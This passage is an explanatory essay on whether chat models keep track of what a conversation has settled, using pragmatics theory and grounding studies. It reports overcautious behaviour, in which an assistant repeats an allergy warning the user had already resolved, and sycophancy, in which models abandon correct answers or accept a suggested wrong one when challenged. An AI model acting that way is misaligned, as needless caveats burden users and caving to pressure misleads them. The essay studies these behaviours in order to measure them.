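# Do language models keep track of what a conversation has settled, or keep hedging regardless?

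## Common ground, grounding and preference training in brief

People who talk to each other build up a stock of things that both sides take as given, which philosophers and linguists call common ground. As it grows, they mostly stop repeating what is in it. It is not obvious that chatbots do the same. They run on large language models, which are programs that write by predicting text piece by piece.

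In an invented exchange, a user planning a dinner writes that she has asked all six guests and none has a food allergy. The assistant replies that nuts are fine in that case and suggests a walnut salad. She asks how long to toast the walnuts. The assistant answers that they need eight minutes at 175°C, and adds that walnuts are a common allergen, so she should check with her guests before serving them.

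The warning is true, but she had already said that she'd checked, and the walnut salad was on the menu because she had. Either the model lost track of this, or it kept track and gave the warning anyway. The output is the same either way, which is a large part of why the question is hard to study.

### Common ground and the context set

Common ground is information that people share and know they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, each man knows she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she writes to both in one message, her visit is common ground between them.

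In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Stalnaker (2002) says that a proposition φ is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the conversation's purposes, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. With A for "everyone accepts that" and B for "everyone believes that", these conditions are Aφ, BAφ, BBAφ and the rest. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason. The simplest reason is believing it, but people also accept propositions when they presume innocence or grant a point for the sake of argument.

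The upper layers still consist of beliefs, and people disagree about whether a language model has any. In another family of theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative, common ground consists of commitments instead. On this view, if Fred promises to mow the lawn, he also commits to not saying or implying that he won't. This view fits the dinner conversation well, because the assistant has said that nuts are fine and anyone can compare its later answers with that statement, whatever goes on inside the model.

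Stalnaker's context set is the set of possible ways the world could be that remain open given the common ground. He calls these the "live options" of the conversation (*Assertion*, 1978, quoted in Sider, *Stalnaker on Assertion*). Suppose Betty and Barney agree that today will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Every world in their context set is dry, but only some are warm. If Betty then reports a forecast of 24°C and Barney raises no objection, the cold worlds drop out of the set. If C is the context set and p is the set of worlds in which an assertion is true, accepting the assertion replaces C with C ∩ p, which leaves C unchanged if p already contains all of it. From then on, what the assertion added is presupposed in the conversation (Pagin, *Pragmatics*, 2007).

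If someone objects to an assertion, it removes no such worlds, although the fact that it was made does become common ground. So a point is settled once it has entered the common ground and nobody has reopened it, not as soon as someone states it. In the dinner conversation, the user's statement and the assistant's reply together rule out every world in which a guest has an allergy.

### Grounding

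This picture assumes that people hear and understand one another. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) thought this left out most of the work people do to make sure they understand each other. If Ann says "She's leaving", Bob may not hear her, may hear "She's sleeping", or may think of the wrong woman, and from then on they have different ideas of their common ground. Grounding is the joint work of establishing that the listener has understood well enough to go on.

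Clark and Schaefer divide grounding into two phases. In the presentation phase one person says something, and in the acceptance phase the partner gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded British conversations a man asks "how much does Norman get off". His partner says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the partner replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". The partner claims to understand by saying "oh" and shows it by giving a relevant answer. If the partner had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known that his question about time off had been misunderstood. This kind of acceptance differs from Stalnaker's, because a listener can show that she has understood a remark and still think it false.

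Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence of understanding from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting a relevant next turn, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a paraphrase, and a word-for-word repetition.

In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum wanted a version that a dialogue system could use during a conversation. The two phases make this difficult because, after "Move the boxcar to Corning", nobody can tell whether the presentation is over or "and load it with oranges" will follow. Traum instead proposes a set of grounding acts, each of which a speaker can perform with a single utterance: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, and cancel. The boxcar order initiates a unit, the instruction about oranges continues it, and the partner's "ok" grounds the whole unit. If the "ok" comes straight after the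 boxcar order, it grounds that order alone, and the instruction about oranges starts a second unit. In this scheme, an acknowledgement signals understanding but not necessarily agreement with the content.

Traum also distrusted one of Clark and Schaefer's kinds of evidence. A partner who carries on may have understood the earlier remark or taken no notice of it. Checking whether the next turn would have made just as much sense without that remark helps to tell these apart. By this test, the walnut warning is weak evidence of understanding, since a careful cook might say the same to someone who had never mentioned her guests.

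Later researchers have adapted the list. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, labelled two collections of human dialogue and split acknowledgement into saying "okay", repeating the information back, using it, and moving on. For example, someone who hears about a trip to Paris and replies that she loves Paris has used the information. The researchers rated a point as highly grounded after a repetition, moderately after an "okay" or a use, and weakly when the listener moved on.

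Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, work with three acts that matter when a model plays the expert:

- Clarification checks what the other person meant. A student says she is the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A follow-up question asks for more, and so implies that the speaker has understood. "Are you happy about the new position?" is one.
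- Acknowledgement signals understanding openly, as "I see" does.

One way to tell the two sorts of question apart is to put "O.K." in front. If the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. Shaikh and colleagues count an acknowledgement only when the utterance does nothing else, so if an assistant says nuts are fine and goes straight to a recipe, the acknowledgement probably wouldn't count. A model could also perform all three acts often and still repeat its warnings, because the counts of these acts don't measure caveats.

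### Presupposition and accommodation

Much of what ends up in the common ground is never asserted. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob might reply that her sister could take a bus, disputing the need for the errand without questioning that Alice has a sister.

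Bob may never have heard of this sister. Normally he will add her to what he and Alice take as given, since Alice presumably knows whether she has one. Accommodation is the term for adding a presupposition to the common ground without discussion because an utterance requires it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, stated the rule that when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence immediately, within limits and so long as nobody objects.

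Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game. Both have a score at every stage, and the score determines which moves are correct. A batter who walks to first base after three balls breaks the rules, and the score doesn't change to give him the fourth ball he needs. Conversational score, however, tends to change so that whatever people say becomes acceptable. Lewis used this to explain why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd when nobody has mentioned Fred's family before, while the reverse order sounds fine. The first half already adds to the score that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing new.

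Accommodation has limits. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father has no reason to doubt that the fiancé exists, but he might well want to talk about the engagement, and mentioning it only as background denies him the chance. The linguist Gerald Gazdar objected on methodological grounds that accommodation protects the theory from every counterexample, because any presupposition that seems to be missing can be said to have been added when needed. Stalnaker replies that he was describing what speakers take for granted when they use certain sentences and then looking for explanations, not offering a definition that one awkward sentence could refute.

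Chatbot users often convey information this way. The question "How long should I toast the walnuts?" presupposes that there are walnuts and that the user plans to toast them. To keep track of the conversation, a model has to register these assumptions as well as the explicit statement about allergies.

### Four kinds of qualification

The allergy warning is a qualification, which here means any addition that limits or softens an answer. There are at least four kinds, and studies of "hedging" often measure different ones.

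| Kind | What it does | Example in the walnut answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim | "Eight minutes is possibly about right." |
| Scope caveat | States the conditions under which a claim fails or needs limiting | "Chopped walnuts brown faster than halves." |
| Safety disclaimer | Warns, refers the user elsewhere or states limits, to prevent harm or liability | "Walnuts are a common allergen, so check with your guests." |
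| Irrelevant distinction | Draws a contrast with a claim that nobody made or needs to rule out | "Toasting walnuts is not the same as candying them." |

A program that searches for words like "possibly" and "might" would catch the hedge but miss the allergy warning, which is stated flatly. The kind of qualification also doesn't show on its own whether it is redundant. The remark about chopped walnuts helps a cook who has not said how she will prepare them, but it is redundant for one who has said she is leaving them in halves. Hedges report doubt, so a hedge about oven times may still be honest three turns later if the assistant's information is still poor. Only the irrelevant distinction is out of place by definition, and identifying one still requires judging what the conversation needed.

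### What a chat model receives

The user remembers her earlier message about the guests, but the model usually has to receive it again as text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every request and labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. In the guide's first example, the input grows from 12 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for a greeting to 30 when the program sends the greeting again with Claude's reply and a new question. Developers can also write the assistant's messages themselves, so the history may contain an acceptance that the model never produced.

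Some newer features let developers avoid resending the whole conversation at each turn. Anthropic has a test feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers for a short time, so the program sends only what is new. OpenAI can also store a conversation, but it bills all the earlier tokens as input at each turn. With this kind of storage, the earlier turns still count as part of the input. When a conversation passes a set length, however, OpenAI's servers can condense the earlier context into a shorter item that is not meant for people to read. A remark about allergies from the first few minutes would then reach the model only in whatever form the condensing left it.

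The dinner conversation is far too short for that, so the user's statement about her guests is still in the input word for word when the model writes its warning. The model may not use it, though. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from the text before it, and its training determines how much any earlier sentence affects those probabilities. The role labels show who wrote each message but not which of its claims the other side accepted. The model isn't given what Lewis calls the conversational score and has to work it out from the transcript.

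### Preference training

How well it does so depends on training, which usually runs in stages. A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text, then trains it on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. In preference training, the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and people or another model rank them. Often the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that example conversations and preference training together might push models to carry out a request before establishing what the user means. Preference training may also contribute to recurring caveats for a simpler reason, which is that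 a ranking applies to a whole response. A rater who prefers the walnut answer for its correct oven time also, in effect, favours the warning attached to it. And a rater who sees only the last question, without the message about the guests, cannot know that the warning is redundant.

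## What the theories say about a repeated caveat

Stalnaker and the other theorists of common ground wrote about people, but their theories make fairly exact predictions about the walnut warning. The theories also allow many exceptions.

### Eight possibilities

Suppose the dinner conversation involves three yes/no questions: whether all six guests are free of food allergies, whether the walnuts are raw, and whether eight minutes at 175°C is enough to toast them. Any combination of answers is possible at the start, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. The user says that nobody has an allergy, and the assistant accepts this, which leaves four possibilities. She adds that the walnuts are raw, and the assistant accepts that too, which leaves two. These differ only in whether eight minutes is enough, which is what she wants to know.

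| What the assistant might say next | Possibilities left, out of two |
|---|---|
| "Eight minutes is enough." | 1 |
| "This assumes that nobody has an allergy." | 2 |
| "This time is for raw walnuts." | 2 |
| "If a guest has an allergy, the salad could make them ill." | 2 |
| "Eight minutes may be enough." | 2 |

The remarks about allergies and raw walnuts are true in both remaining possibilities, so accepting them changes nothing. This holds for the warning with "if" too, at least on the simplest logical reading, where a conditional counts as true whenever its condition is false. The hedge in the last row also leaves two possibilities, but she learns from it that the assistant can't settle her question.

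The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* reports Stalnaker's rule that an assertion must be true in some, but not all, of the possibilities still open in the conversation. To assert what the conversation already presupposes is, in Stalnaker's words, "to attempt to do something that is already done".

When a sentence seems to break this rule, listeners look for something else the speaker could mean. One example in Sider's handout is "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Both are names for Venus, so on the theory of names that Stalnaker assumed, the sentence means only that Venus is Venus, which rules nothing out. A listener who isn't sure what the names refer to will take the speaker to mean that both names refer to the same planet, which does rule something out.

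The rule doesn't quite apply to the walnut warning as the assistant worded it. The assistant said that walnuts are a common allergen, a general fact the user may not have known. If that counts as a fourth yes/no question, the two open possibilities become four and the warning rules out two. The warning is then informative, but the user's decisions no longer depend on it.

A different theory is more useful for that complaint. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation normally expect each other to cooperate, and he listed maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. The two maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to give no more than that. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Grice wrote that someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed an oven cloth, although it may be useful later. Similarly,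 the allergy warning was relevant earlier, before the host had asked her guests.

Grice was unsure about the maxim against giving too much information. He thought the excess might only waste time, and that the maxim of relation might already cover whatever is wrong with it. More interestingly, he worried that hearers may assume the excess has some point and so be misled.

### What the user may infer

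Grice gives the example of a man who has started work in a bank. Someone asks how he is getting on, and a friend replies that the man likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The listener assumes the friend had a reason for mentioning prison and may conclude that the man is the sort of person who might steal.

Another of his cases is closer to the caveat. A wants to know whether something is true, and B says that it is, adds that it is certain, and gives the evidence. If A thinks B is rambling, A may doubt that B is as certain as he claims. If A thinks B added all this on purpose, A will gather that the matter is controversial.

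The dinner host is in A's position. If she takes the assistant to be cooperative, she has to explain why it brought up allergies again. Perhaps it doubts that she asked everyone, has some reason to think that asking wasn't enough, or took no notice of what she told it.

The instruction to check with her guests also makes sense only if the answer is still unknown. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants take different things for granted. In one of his examples, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks "how old is he?", and Bob can correct her. In another, Alice refers to a man at a party as the one drinking a martini. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he also knows whom she means, so he may not correct her. The host can likewise use a turn to say that she has already asked, or she can ignore the warning and continue with the walnuts, in which case neither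 side has confirmed that the point still stands.

Experimental evidence suggests that people read doubt into redundant remarks. For *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) recruited 700 people for each of three experiments and gave them short stories about everyday activities. In one story, John comes home from the grocery store, and his roommate tells another roommate that John paid the cashier. Since nearly everyone pays, the remark is redundant. Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other readers rated the same stories without the remark, so that nobody's first rating could influence a second. The averages below cover all 24 stories.

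| How the roommate put it | Rating without the remark | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

So a true remark about something readers already assumed made them less sure of it. When the story began by saying that John is usually broke and often doesn't pay, the remark was new information, and the ratings hardly changed (48.0 without it and 45.7 with it, in the version with the exclamation mark). The ratings also didn't fall when the roommate said that John had bought apples.

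A follow-up, *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, had participants explain their answers, because ratings alone don't show what readers were thinking. Low ratings mostly reflected the suspected inference, but a few participants drew the inference, rejected it and gave a high rating. People with stronger reasoning abilities were more likely to draw it.

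This is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The remark was redundant because of what everyone knows about shops, and Kravtchenko and Demberg deliberately left out repetition of things already said. Their readers were also judging a character in a story, whereas the host would be wondering about her own guests. Still, the difference between the wordings suggests that a flat disclaimer at the end of an answer may cause only a little doubt, and the same disclaimer under the word "Important" may cause more. Users who see a warning in every answer may stop looking for a point in it. They would then avoid the false inference, but they might also skip a warning that mattered.

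A speaker can also block the inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker's wording suggests there is reason to doubt that she sees something red, and she cancels the suggestion by adding that she doesn't mean that. An assistant repeating an allergy warning could do the same by writing "You've already checked for allergies, so this is only for anyone you pass the recipe on to."

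### When repeating is right

People often repeat points that a conversation has already settled. The computational linguist Marilyn Walker called this a paradox in *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*, because such remarks look like actions whose effects are already in place. She studied 55 conversations from a radio programme on which callers asked a host for financial advice. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* reports that about 12% of the utterances were redundant, meaning that something already said entailed, presupposed or implied them. Walker argued that a rule against redundancy suits speakers who have everything they know in mind at once, see every consequence of it, accept whatever they hear and care only about keeping the number of utterances down. The callers and the host were not like that, and she found three uses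 for their redundant remarks.

Some repetitions show understanding. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) discusses a conversation in which a caller named Ray asks whether his mother's income from a savings certificate means he can't claim her as a dependent. The host says "yes it does", Ray says "it does", and the host says "yup that knocks her out". Ray's repetition is evidence that he heard the answer. A paraphrase would have been better evidence because it would also have shown how he understood the answer.

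Other remarks spell out a consequence. The host explains that people in a company pension scheme were not eligible for a certain retirement account, the caller says his company has a pension, and the host replies "then you're not eligible for eighty one". The caller could have worked that out himself, but after the reply each of them knows that the other has drawn the conclusion.

The third use is reminding. The host advises a caller to spread out her money, which is all in six-month certificates. They then talk about retirement investments for fourteen utterances, after which he tells her again that he would like the certificates spread out and that they are all for six months. *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure* explains why this is odd if topics work as a stack. Once the retirement topic is finished, the certificates should be back on top and easy to recall. The host seems to have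 allowed for a listener whose memory doesn't work that way. Across the whole programme, Walker found that 24 of the 32 remarks that spelled out an inference came within two turns of the facts behind it, compared with 43 of 82 paraphrases. She took this as evidence that people draw inferences mainly from what is currently in mind. A chat model may have the entire transcript in its input, but the person reading its answer doesn't have it all in mind, so a reminder can still help her.

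In all these examples the speaker treats the settled point as settled. An assistant could do the same by writing "Since nobody has an allergy, go ahead and toast them for eight minutes." The opening clause removes no possibilities, but it shows the host that the assistant has kept track of what she said. "Check with your guests" treats the same point as open. A study that counted every redundant sentence as a failure would group the two together, even though only the second suggests that the assistant has not kept track.

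There is also a case for the warning itself, because the assistant has only the host's word about her guests, and it can accept her statement for the purposes of the conversation without believing it. On Walker's account, a shared belief is only as strong as the weakest assumption behind it, and one that rests on the partner's silence is weaker than one the partner has confirmed. The host said only "I don't think anyone has allergies," which would be weak grounds for serving a walnut salad even if the assistant had accepted it without comment.

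Whether a caveat is worth repeating also depends on the stakes. Walker simulated pairs of agents planning together and found that redundant strategies, which waste effort on simple and forgiving tasks, become effective when a task requires close coordination or difficult inferences, or leaves no room for error. A mistake that could cause a severe allergic reaction fits the last case. Roughly, repeating the caveat is worthwhile when p × q × H is greater than c, where p is the chance that the settled point is false, q is the chance that a reminder leads the user to discover this in time, H is the harm she would then avoid, and c is the burden of the reminder, including any needless doubt. The best argument for repeating the warning is probably that asking the guests makes p small but not zero, while H could be very large. But q is low, because someone who has already asked all six guests is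 unlikely to ask them again, even after a third or fourth warning.

Timing also counts against a repeated caveat. Walker proposed that speakers must show disagreement as soon as they detect it, since otherwise the other person will assume they have accepted what was said and build on it. When the programme's host recommends putting 15 thousand dollars into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, a caller named Ruth checks that she has understood the amount and then says "Gee. Not at my age." Similarly, an assistant that doubted the report about the guests should have said so before it suggested a walnut salad. If it still has doubts when the user asks about toasting, the whole salad is in question, and a note after the oven time is an odd way to raise the problem.

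A settled point can also reopen. If the host mentions that a neighbour is joining them, her statement about six guests doesn't cover the seventh, so the allergy question is open again. If she asks whether she can sell the leftovers at a school fair, what was good enough for planning a dinner may no longer be enough, because she would be feeding strangers.

Other people may also read the answer. She might forward the recipe to a friend who wasn't part of the conversation and doesn't share its common ground. Grice compared information to money because the giver often doesn't know how the recipient will use it. This is a real reason for some caveats, but it would also justify repeating every caveat in every answer. A user who wants a version to pass on can ask for one.

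### What a test has to separate

A test that measures only the warning can't distinguish a model that lost track of what the conversation settled about the guests from one that kept track and warned anyway.

An experiment should test whether the model can report what the conversation has settled. For example, the experimenter can ask it whether the user has said anything about her guests' allergies. The question should go into a separate copy of the conversation, because in the original it would act as a reminder.

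Using the point is a further step. If the host asks for a dessert, a model that builds on what she said can suggest an almond cake without asking about nuts. An answer about toasting that contains no warning isn't enough to show that the model is using what she said, since a model that never gives warnings would also omit the warning.

The model also has to retain the point, so the experimenter should repeat both measurements after, say, five turns about other things and again after twenty. A reminder may be reasonable after a long digression, as it was on the radio programme, so it makes sense to score "since nobody has an allergy" separately from "check with your guests".

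A minimal experiment on the warning itself would end every conversation by asking how long to toast the walnuts, and vary only what came before that question.

| Version | Earlier exchange | Is an allergy warning redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | The user has asked all six guests and none has an allergy. The assistant replies that nuts are fine. | Yes |
| Unsettled | The user has asked all six guests and they can all come at seven. The assistant suggests a time to serve. | No |
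| Mentioned but not accepted | The user supposes that none of the six has an allergy. The assistant replies that she should ask them. | No |

If the model warns about equally often in all three versions, the warning is a habit that has little to do with the conversation. If it warns often in the unsettled version and rarely in the other two, it is probably reacting to whether allergies have come up at all. It is responding to what the two sides have accepted only if it warns less in the settled version than in both of the others. If it hardly ever warns in any version, the experiment is inconclusive, and the experimenter needs a riskier ingredient.

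This design spares raters the hard task of judging whether a caveat is redundant, because the version determines the answer. They only mark whether the final reply contains an allergy warning, which they can do without seeing the earlier turns. Each version needs many runs because a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

Kravtchenko and Demberg set a useful precedent by putting the same remark into two stories that differed only in what readers could take for granted. To check in advance that the stories worked, they had people rate the habitual activities, which averaged 83.4 after an ordinary opening and 39.2 after an opening like the one about John being broke. An experimenter using the walnut conversations could likewise ask people who read the settled version whether they consider the allergy question closed.

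If the experimenter writes the assistant's earlier reply, the wording is identical across runs, but the model itself hasn't accepted what the user said. Having the model generate the reply avoids this problem, but the experimenter must then discard the runs in which it didn't accept what the user said.

A model may also drop its warning for a bad reason. Suppose the host hasn't asked her six guests about allergies and says "Oh, come on, everybody eats walnuts." This puts pressure on the model but adds no information about the guests. If the warning disappears as readily here as in the settled version, the model may only be giving way to insistence, so researchers have also compared clarification with plain pushback. Pressure can also lead a model to bring back a warning it had rightly dropped. After the settled version, a bare "Are you sure?" is no reason to mention allergies again, but "My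 neighbour is coming too, and I haven't asked her" is a very good one.

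## How models build shared understanding compared with people

Researchers who compare models with people in conversation have mostly counted questions and acknowledgements, and hardly ever warnings. Their results are good evidence on whether models check what a user means, but weaker evidence on whether models stop repeating what a user has already accepted. A few experiments with picture descriptions come close to testing this second question.

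### Writing the expert's next message

For *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 human conversations from each of three collections: English lessons in a chatroom, online emotional support, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Each conversation has an expert (the teacher, supporter or persuader). For each expert message, the researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 the original conversation up to that point and had it write the expert's next message, so every model message has a human counterpart written from the same context. GPT-4 labelled both sets of messages.

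The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. The table gives the percentage of expert messages that contain each act, with the human figure first.

| Setting | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
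| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

The results vary a lot around the average. In the lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. The gap in acknowledgements is probably inflated, because ChatGPT tends to write "I understand" followed by two paragraphs of advice, which isn't counted as an acknowledgement.

A model could also match the human rates but ask its questions in the wrong places. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters. They multiplied it by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the emotional support conversations, ChatGPT 3.5 scored 12 for follow-ups, 3 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifications. Pairs of therapists and counsellors who wrote the next message for the same conversations were also far from perfect agreement.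 They scored 36, 29 and 48, though the last score is based on only four clarifications.

The researchers then told the model to ask clarification and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what people say, without overdoing it. The model still overdid it, with follow-ups rising from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Shaikh and colleagues describe the gain in agreement as minimal. That seems a little harsh for follow-ups, where the score rose from 12 to 26, but agreement on clarifications ended up slightly worse than chance.

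### What preference training changed

*Grounding Gaps* is often cited for the finding that preference training reduces grounding acts, and its abstract summarises the result that way. The detailed numbers are less tidy. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations and then applied DPO, with these results for emotional support:

| Grounding act | Share of messages before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Agreement with humans before DPO | After DPO |
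|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 20.0 | 16.0 | 18 | 15 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.1 | 19.1 | 27 | 19 |
| Clarifications | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12 | 10 |

Only follow-ups became rarer. Each message gets at most one label, so the shares can be added, and their total rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. After DPO, the model acknowledged more often than the human supporters, who did so in 12.9% of their messages.

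Agreement with the humans about where each act belongs fell in every row. These before-and-after differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the trend during training is better evidence. Across ten versions of the model saved during DPO, agreement declined fairly steadily for all three acts (correlations of −0.70, −0.89 and −0.78).

They also compared versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Follow-ups fell there too, from 15.2% to 11.2% with DPO and to 12.1% with PPO, a method that uses a reward model. Acknowledgements fell slightly with both methods, while clarifications fell slightly with DPO but rose with PPO. Agreement dropped for every act under both methods, by about 40% on average. In both models, then, preference training led to fewer follow-up questions and worse placement of all three acts, perhaps because raters tend to prefer answers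 without questions. Its effect on how often the models used acknowledgements differed between the two.

If an assistant has become more willing to acknowledge the dinner host's messages but worse at judging when to, it may say "I see" and sound attentive while ignoring what she told it about her guests.

### Real conversations

Crowdworkers produced many of the conversations in *Grounding Gaps*, and those conversations never continued from the model's own replies. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead studied logs of real use, covering 55,344 conversations with OpenAI's models from the public WildChat collection and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant.

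They sorted what people and assistants do into three groups:

- Advancing acts, such as follow-ups and acknowledgements, signal that the speaker has understood.
- Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding. The user may correct the assistant (a repair), put the same request in other words (a reformulation) or start again in a new session (a restart).
- Disambiguating acts come when it is unclear whether the two sides understand each other. They include clarifications and also overresponses, which give more than the other person reasonably asked for. The researchers' example is an assistant that is asked for a story and replies with a plan for writing one and an extra example.

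The study's best-known result is that models clarify a third as often as people, in 2% of turns against 6%. But the people in this comparison are users, whose job differs from an assistant's, and human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns. The result for follow-ups is more convincing, because users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparisons are rough because the tasks differ between collections.

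The study's closest measure of unnecessary caveats is overresponses, which made up 45% of the models' turns and 5% of the human assistants' turns. A needless allergy warning would presumably count as an overresponse, but so would a second recipe, and the label doesn't show whether the extra material concerned something already settled. The models also acknowledged more than the human assistants did, which fits the DPO result for Mistral.

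Users fixed most of the misunderstandings. They corrected the model in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person, and in 10.7% of WildChat sessions they retried something from the previous half hour. Trouble also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of opening turns were repairs or other addressing acts, but after one such turn, the chance of another on the next turn was 30%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may just be hard throughout.

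The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the user's first message whether the user would later follow up, clarify or correct the assistant, and kept the messages with the clearest predictions. The prediction determines whether a tested model should respond with a follow-up question, a clarification or neither. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost never asked anything, so they were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise. A small Llama model reached 54% when the prediction model determined when it should ask.

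Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" supposedly calls for a clarification, but a list of common causes would be a good answer for many people. More importantly for the question of repeated caveats, each test consists of an opening message and one reply, so nothing has been settled yet.

### When the user asks "Are you sure?"

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 mathematical word problems, about half of which have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. The models solved 85% to 98% of the answerable problems. On the unanswerable ones, they mostly gave a number anyway, and only 18% to 45% of the time did they respond suitably, such as by saying that the problem has no answer.

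Depending on the model, between 42% (Microsoft's Phi-4) and 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of these wrong answers mentioned the difficulty, according to an automatic classifier that is only about 75% accurate. So a model can hedge by mentioning that something is missing and then, in the same reply, carry on as if it weren't.

The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested another answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any problem. None of these challenges adds information about the problem, so a good partner would check its work, keep a correct answer and fix a wrong one.

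GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to answerable problems, but also over 70% of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its mistakes on these problems but abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers on the answerable problems but was much easier to sway on the unanswerable ones, where it accepted the suggested answer, 36, in 1,127 cases, more than any other model. GPT-4o gave 36 no more often after that suggestion than after the other challenges.

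None of the five models reliably distinguished a challenge to a correct answer from a challenge to a wrong one. GPT-4o defended its mistakes almost as firmly as its correct answers, so its near-perfect score on the correct ones does not show good tracking. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were tested on one kind of task, and Lachenmaier and colleagues expect some of them to be outdated soon.

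### Presuming too much and repeating too much

Lachenmaier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models asked more clarification questions than people did, and asked more of them as the conversation went on. Other evidence shows models asking too few, but both patterns can come from failing to keep track of what the conversation has settled.

Suppose a model checks a point with the user in a share r of cases, regardless of what the two have established. It will check needlessly in r of the cases where the point is settled and guess in 1 − r of the cases where it is open. If r is 0.1, for example, the model rarely checks needlessly but guesses nine times out of ten when it should ask. A prompt that only raises r reduces guessing but adds needless checks, which is roughly what happened with clarifications when the researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 to ask more. To make both mistakes rarer,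 the model has to check less often when the point is settled than when it is open.

A model may ask questions and give warnings at different rates. The assistant in the dinner conversation might never ask whether the oven has a fan, which would affect the toasting time, but still warn about allergies in every answer. A single reply could then presume too much about the oven while needlessly repeating the allergy warning.

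*Grounding Gaps*, *Navigating Rifts* and the study of unanswerable maths problems mainly reveal the first mistake because they examined moments when a person had asked something, or when the user's message was missing something, and counted the questions the model failed to ask. They did not count how often a model brought up something already settled.

Jokinen, Schneider and Mori (2024), in *Towards Harnessing Large Language Models for Comprehension of Conversational Grounding*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could tell what had been settled in two text conversations in which one person asked another about a table of data. The model had to classify the latest message as open acceptance, acceptance by moving on, or a request for clarification. It correctly classified 5 of 6 open acceptances, 1 of 3 acceptances by moving on, and neither of the 2 requests for clarification.

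The model did better at listing the facts that had been established, but it once listed something as agreed too early. When a user asked whether there was really no column for the type of work, the model added "type of work" to the list of agreed columns before the other person had replied. He then said he had left out a column called "category", and the model corrected its list. These results come from two conversations and a model from 2023, so they support only weak conclusions.

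### Describing the same picture six times

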